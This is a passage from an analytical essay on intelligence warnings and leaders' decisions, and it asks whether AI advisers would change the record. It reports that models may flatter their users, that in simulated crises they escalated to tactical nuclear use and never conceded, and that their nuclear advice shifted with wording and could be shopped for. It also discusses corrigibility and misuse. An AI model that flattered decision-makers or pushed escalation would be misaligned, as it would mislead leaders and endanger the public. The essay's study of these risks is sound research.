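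*Preventing Terrorist Attacks*, an earlier Belfer Center paper by Dahl, compares a failure with a success. In 1993 American agencies failed to prevent the first bombing of the World Trade Center. A few months later the same agencies, without any reorganization, arrested a group that was preparing to bomb the United Nations headquarters and two road tunnels in New York. The FBI had an informant in the group. Dahl thinks the earlier attack had also made investigators look harder for other extremists and made senior officials more willing to listen.

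This is good evidence that warnings can prevent attacks, but weaker evidence about how presidents and prime ministers decide. Police officers and FBI agents made most of the decisions, and arresting a man who is trying to buy machine guns is much easier than abandoning a war.

### Peaceful crises and opened files

Studies of international crises reduce the bias by including crises that ended peacefully. Holsti compared the crises of 1914 and 1962, and the studies of American presidents covered several dozen decisions. In those studies, careful decision-making was associated with better outcomes. But if advisers persuade a president not to make a threat, researchers may have no crisis to include. Jost's data are less vulnerable to this problem because he recorded countries' institutions over seven decades, and a government can't easily hide a failed international crisis. His data still cannot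 show which piece of advice preserved peace in a given year.

The invasion scare can be compared with what happened in Poland a year later. On 12 December 1981, the Polish government used its army to impose martial law and crush Solidarity. American officials told reporters that they had lacked intelligence. *US Intelligence and the Polish Crisis 1980-1981* (MacEachin, 2001), a review published by the CIA, uses declassified reports and Soviet-bloc archives to show that this was wrong. Kuklinski had given the CIA detailed information on the plans for martial law, but analysts and policymakers did not believe that Polish troops would suppress their fellow citizens on such a scale unless Soviet forces invaded.

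Washington gave no public warning in the six weeks before the crackdown. General Wojciech Jaruzelski, who ordered it, later said that he had taken the silence as acceptance, though he had an interest in claiming this. It is hard to infer that publicity worked in 1980 and silence failed in 1981, because Moscow in 1980 could leave the problem to the Poles, whereas Jaruzelski could leave it only to Moscow. MacEachin, who had worked on the CIA's analysis of the crisis, argues more convincingly that the United States had the information but its analysts misread it.

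Reviews of past forecasts are an imperfect measure of how often agencies are right. The CIA's reviews in the 1950s could easily have counted a warning as a mistake if it had prevented the event it predicted. Britain's 1951 review classed eight of 36 papers as "not yet proved incorrect", and the reviewers admitted that they had sometimes worded judgements vaguely enough to leave a wide margin of error.

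### Advertised successes and hindsight

Governments publicize some of their successes. In October 2005 the White House published a list of ten serious al-Qaeda plots that it said the United States and its allies had disrupted. When Dahl wrote five years later, little was known about several of them. In 2003 President Bush had listed a group from near Buffalo, New York, among the al-Qaeda cells that the authorities had broken up. The men had trained at an al-Qaeda camp, but investigators found no firm evidence that they were planning an attack.

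Dahl also cites researchers at Syracuse University, who found that about one in five international terrorism cases in the five years after September 2001 led to a conviction. The plots in the other cases may still have been real, because officials who make arrests early may have little evidence to show a court.

The number of successes also depends on who counts them. In *39 Terror Plots Foiled Since 9/11*, Carafano, Zuckerman and McNeill (2011) gave most of the credit to Bush-era policies on collecting and sharing intelligence. Dahl's list for nearly the same period has 121 unsuccessful plots, partly because he also counted plots against Americans abroad.

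Agencies have judged their own influence generously too. From 1955 the CIA kept quarterly lists of the estimates it believed had contributed to national policy. According to Riehle, in one list the agency credited a July 1958 estimate with helping to shape a policy paper dated that May. He assumes the agency had briefed officials on a draft of the estimate.

Leaks after a failure also distort the record. Officials who gave a warning have reason to publicize it, as with the later accounts of Gabbard's warning about Iran. Officials who were warned have reason to deny it, as American officials did over Poland in 1981.

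Hindsight also makes old warnings look clearer than they were. The "first law of intelligence failure", proposed by the intelligence scholar James Wirtz, whom the Belfer Center paper quotes, is that after a surprise attack somebody always finds that the intelligence was there. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff asked people to read about a little-known war between Britain and the Gurkhas of Nepal and estimate the chances of four outcomes. People who had been told that a particular outcome occurred rated it as more likely than people who had not, even when he asked them to answer as if they did not know. *The Illusion of Understanding*, a chapter of Daniel Kahneman's *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, describes how people also prefer stories about a few striking events to stories about the countless events that failed to happen.

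Secrecy and hindsight make leaders look worse at using warnings than they are. Official boasting makes them look better, though not necessarily by the same amount.

### What the famous cases can still prove

Selection effects distort estimates of how often something happens, but one well-documented case is still enough to prove that an accurate warning does not always prevent a disaster. Ukraine in 2022 is especially strong evidence because the United States published its forecast before the invasion, so hindsight cannot have improved it. The CIA's director had also flown to Moscow to deliver the warning in person, according to The Cipher Brief's *Why Correct Intelligence Often Fails*. The Battle of Midway also proves that a warning can change a commander's decision and its outcome.

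Claims about what leaders usually do are much less certain. The NYU Center on International Cooperation may be right that early warning of conflict rarely leads to timely political action, but a list of wars cannot prove this because it omits wars that someone prevented. Outsiders also cannot check an intelligence chief's claim that most successes remain secret, though it may be true.

A fair count would start with every warning an agency issued, including false alarms, and record what the leader did before anyone knew how events would turn out. Researchers would also need the adversary's files to learn why an expected attack never came. They have many of those files for Poland, because the communist governments that kept them fell from power, but they don't have Russia's for the autumn of 2022.

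## Does the record carry over to AI advisers?

Herd (2024) says in *Instruction-following AGI is easier and more likely than value aligned AGI* that developers will probably first try to build AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI with roughly the range of human abilities) that follows instructions. This avoids the hard problem of specifying human values precisely enough for a machine to act on them. But an obedient AI can still do harm if its user has poor judgement. In *0. CAST*, Max Harms advocates AI whose only goal is to stay "corrigible", or open to correction by the people in charge of it. He concedes that such AI would be extremely vulnerable to misuse, and thinks the most powerful systems should answer only to "wise representatives".

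One reply is that the AI could make its user wiser. *Corrigibility Scales To Value Alignment* (2026), an essay on the blog Bayesian Investor, argues that the person in charge should trust a corrigible AI's advice more as evidence builds up that the AI is helpful, and would then be less likely to do something foolish against that advice. The essay calls this argument speculative and admits that the person might get into the habit of approving whatever the AI proposes.

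Other writers apply the idea to governments. *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), from Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI, suggests that good AI assistants "could prevent catastrophic decisions" by helping people understand fast-moving events. Goldhaber, in *Wise AI Advisors at the Hinge of History*, imagines every government listening to trusted AI advisers and so understanding what its own moves and its rivals' would lead to. An AI adviser here means one that informs or counsels a leader who still makes the decision. Like the case for better spies and ministers, the argument assumes that leaders decide more safely when they have better information and advice.

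### What AI changes at each step

AI could help most with the first step, getting accurate information, when the facts exist but nobody has put them together. In 1962, software that could compare all the reports from Cuba overnight might have found the few that mattered sooner. It would have helped less in Kabul in 2021, where the outcome depended on choices that Afghan soldiers had not yet made.

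At the second step, a leader could question an AI adviser directly instead of waiting for a summary that several offices had edited. Lyndon Johnson might have learned this way that three groups of officials doubted bombing would work. But someone has to decide which files the AI can read. The generals who planned the Kargil operation hid it from their own air force and would presumably have kept it out of a shared database too.

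The third step is belief. An AI adviser has no career to protect, so it lacks the motive that led Stalin's intelligence chief to play down reports of German war plans. But it may still flatter its user, because developers often train models to produce answers that people rate highly. Goldhaber lists this risk first among his reasons for doubting his own proposal, since advisers might entrench what each person already believes.

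Forethought's *Desired behaviour for AI advising humans on important decisions* (2026) describes a small test of how ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini advise people. In one scenario, the head of an AI company asks what to do after the safety team recommends a pause that rivals are unlikely to match. The models mostly gave detailed strategic analysis, and rarely asked whether the executive was deciding in the right way or pointed out the executive's likely biases. The test was informal, and the author compared the answers with his own idea of good advice. But William Bundy's group had a similar weakness when it considered how to expand the war in Vietnam without considering whether to.

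AI does not obviously change what a leader wants, which matters most at the fourth step. In another of Forethought's scenarios, an executive dismisses safety researchers' worries as science fiction and asks how to justify giving them few resources. In the answer the author considers ideal, the AI says it disagrees and then gives a reasonable and honest justification. A president could use the same help to sell a war. An AI adviser could write the best case for the war without the pressure that Rovner says leaders put on analysts, although doubters might give that case less weight than an intelligence agency's findings.

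The earlier invented figures for the five steps show how much this could matter. If AI raised the first three steps from 80 to 95 per cent, the whole chain would succeed in

0.95³ × 0.8² ≈ 55 per cent

of cases, up from 33. If the leader is set on a policy and changes course only one time in five, the same improvement raises the figure from 8 to 14 per cent.

The fifth step depends on the adversary, who may have AI advisers too. Better information can make either side bolder, and fast advice to both could leave less time to reconsider. Forethought proposes tools that would serve both sides, such as negotiating software that keeps each government's secrets and AI inspectors that check treaty compliance without leaking what they see. These would address Fearon's two causes of war, because governments could reveal their strength more safely and trust each other's promises more. But each government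 would have to trust software that others might have built or altered. Forethought also warns that tools for making binding commitments could start a race to extort opponents with credible threats.

### Models in simulated crises

Several researchers have tested how AI models behave in a crisis. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games, with 329 turns in total. On each turn, the two models playing assessed the situation, forecast each other's next move, announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

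No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing. The mildest action any of them chose was a return to the starting position, which made up 6.9 per cent of choices. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86 per cent of its games, Gemini in 79 per cent and GPT-5.2 in 64 per cent. GPT-5.2 used them in 17 per cent of open-ended games and in every game with a time limit. All-out nuclear war was rare. Gemini chose it once, and twice the game's random accidents turned a lesser action by GPT-5.2 into full nuclear war.

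The models also repeated a mistake of human analysts by expecting a pattern to continue. In one game, GPT-5.2 acted with restraint for 18 turns, often doing less than it had threatened. Gemini identified the pattern and, on the last turn, forecast a conventional mobilization, but GPT-5.2 launched a nuclear campaign. Israeli analysts had likewise grown used to Egyptian exercises before Egypt attacked in October 1973.

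The models' refusal to concede is worrying, since a concession like Kennedy's over the missiles in Turkey can help to end a crisis. But they were playing a game with a winner and a loser, so conceding could mean defeat. The scenarios with deadlines also differed in other ways from those without, so the deadlines may not fully explain the change in GPT-5.2.

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, came closer to testing advice. They asked eight models to recommend what a government should do in 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. They collected about 380,000 answers by varying the country and the wording and asking each question five times. In the escalation scenarios, the share of answers that recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons ranged from 8 per cent for ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM, both Chinese models. Most of these answers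 recommended threats. Seven of the eight models recommended nuclear options most often when advising North Korea.

A model often gave different advice when the researchers repeated a question with the options in a new order. All five answers to the same question agreed for only 43 per cent of the escalation questions. A leader could exploit this by asking until he heard what he wanted. If a model recommended a nuclear threat 20 per cent of the time in answer to a question, a leader who asked it five times would have a 67 per cent chance (1 − 0.8⁵) of hearing that recommendation at least once.

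Simple instructions can also change how aggressive a model is. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) had a small model, Mistral-7B, play eight countries in a simulated 14-day crisis, ten times for each version of the instructions. They scored each action from −2, for steps such as opening peace talks, to 60, for nuclear escalation. Telling the model to write down ways of reducing the risk before acting cut the average score by 57 per cent, from 6.37 to 2.76. Making its answers less random cut the score by 48 per cent. Nuclear actions fell to zero with the de-escalation instruction, but they were already rare, at about six across all ten original runs.

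Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict such models in national security are premature. But they tested only one model and did not measure whether the countries achieved their aims, so the calmer advice might have been worse in other respects. If fewer than 50 words can make a model more cautious, as their result suggests, a leader who wants bolder advice may also need only a few words to get it.

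All three studies are weak evidence about leaders with AI advisers, because they tested what models chose or recommended, not what people did with the advice. On the first day of the Cuban missile crisis, most of Kennedy's advisers leaned towards military action, but he eventually chose a blockade. Developers have also since released stronger models, which may behave differently.

### Whether officers follow the machine

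How people respond to AI advice is a separate question. "Automation bias" means relying on a machine too much, and "algorithm aversion" means rejecting its advice when it is right. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public from nine countries who were of similar age and had attended university.

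Participants had a few seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then usually received a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. In the easier rounds with AI advice, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's recommendation in 3.9 per cent of trials, and the public in 9.0 per cent. After adjusting for differences such as experience with AI, the researchers estimated that when the AI was wrong, cadets followed it 8 per cent of the time and the public 18 per cent.

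Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4 per cent of trials and the public in 45.1 per cent. These figures probably exaggerate the aversion. The cadets' percentage is based on 516 trials, almost exactly the number of easier trials in which they would have received any AI advice (about 44 per cent of 1,180). The count therefore seems to include trials in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer and there was nothing to change.

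The cadets changed their answers about equally often for an AI and for a human analyst. They were nearly twice as likely to change them when told that the adviser had been extensively tested. Encouragingly, this suggests that people with suitable training can judge an AI adviser by its reliability. But the public survey was in 2022 and the cadet survey was in 2025, after AI had become much more familiar. The task of identifying an aircraft also had a right answer, and none of the participants had a policy to defend.

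Rejecting good advice can be deadly. In 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing everyone aboard. According to Kahn and colleagues, the crew did not accept their combat system's correct identification of the aircraft as civilian. Kahn and colleagues also cite research that found more automation bias when a system was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Leaders might therefore check an AI adviser less as it improves, and be less prepared for its rare mistakes. Israel's leaders may have relied too heavily in this way on the secret technical source they trusted to warn them of war in 1973.

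### AI in the Iran war

The 2026 war on Iran is an example of AI speeding up military decisions. American forces reportedly made extensive use of the Maven Smart System, which combines data from many sources and helps identify targets. Kahn and colleagues cite a report that it brought information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days. The system helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026).

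One strike hit a school in the Iranian town of Minab and killed about 120 children. Press reports citing American officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Palantir, which makes Maven, says there is no evidence that its software was at fault (Outlook India, *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, 2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude at the time. The Next Web reported in June that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

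The public evidence therefore does not show whether AI caused the error. If the intelligence was out of date, officers could have made the same mistake without AI. But speed makes such mistakes harder to catch. A thousand targets a day is one every 86 seconds. If 1 per cent of the listed targets were wrong, ten strikes a day would hit the wrong place.

Maven helped officers choose targets after Trump had decided to fight. The published accounts of that decision describe warnings and encouragement from people, so Minab is better evidence about AI in targeting than about AI advising a president on war.

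### An adviser that leaders need not fear

The best reason to expect AI advice to work differently is that leaders would have less reason to fear the adviser. In Jost's account, leaders shut out officials they feared, but an AI adviser commands no troops and doesn't compete for anyone's job. Johnson might have privately asked one to compare leaving Vietnam in 1965 with leaving several years later, which nobody in his planning groups did, though he would still have had to trust that nobody else could read the conversation.

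A leader could also learn how often an AI adviser is right. Nehru could not easily have known how many of his defence advisers' past objections had been mistaken. An AI adviser could make thousands of numerical forecasts for officials to score. Forethought suggests that AI systems with strong records might help rival governments agree on what to expect. Scoring would work better for common events than for nuclear war, because there is no series of past nuclear wars to check forecasts against.

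The best reason to expect the old pattern to continue with AI advisers is that several leaders heard accurate warnings and went ahead anyway. Johnson did so when he sent ground troops to Vietnam in 1965, and Trump did so in Iran. An AI adviser could have repeated those warnings more clearly, but neither man's choice depended only on the facts. A commenter on Forethought's *AI tools for strategic awareness* who has experience in scenario planning says that much of the value of planning comes from decision makers thinking through possible futures together. If AI did this for them, they might receive a better report but understand it less well.

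An obedient AI adviser also removes a check that human advisers provide. Jami Miscik could threaten to resign over Iraq, and the dismissal of the National Intelligence Council's acting chair in 2025 became news. An AI adviser can say it disagrees, but it cannot resign in protest, and a president could change its instructions and ask again without anyone else knowing.
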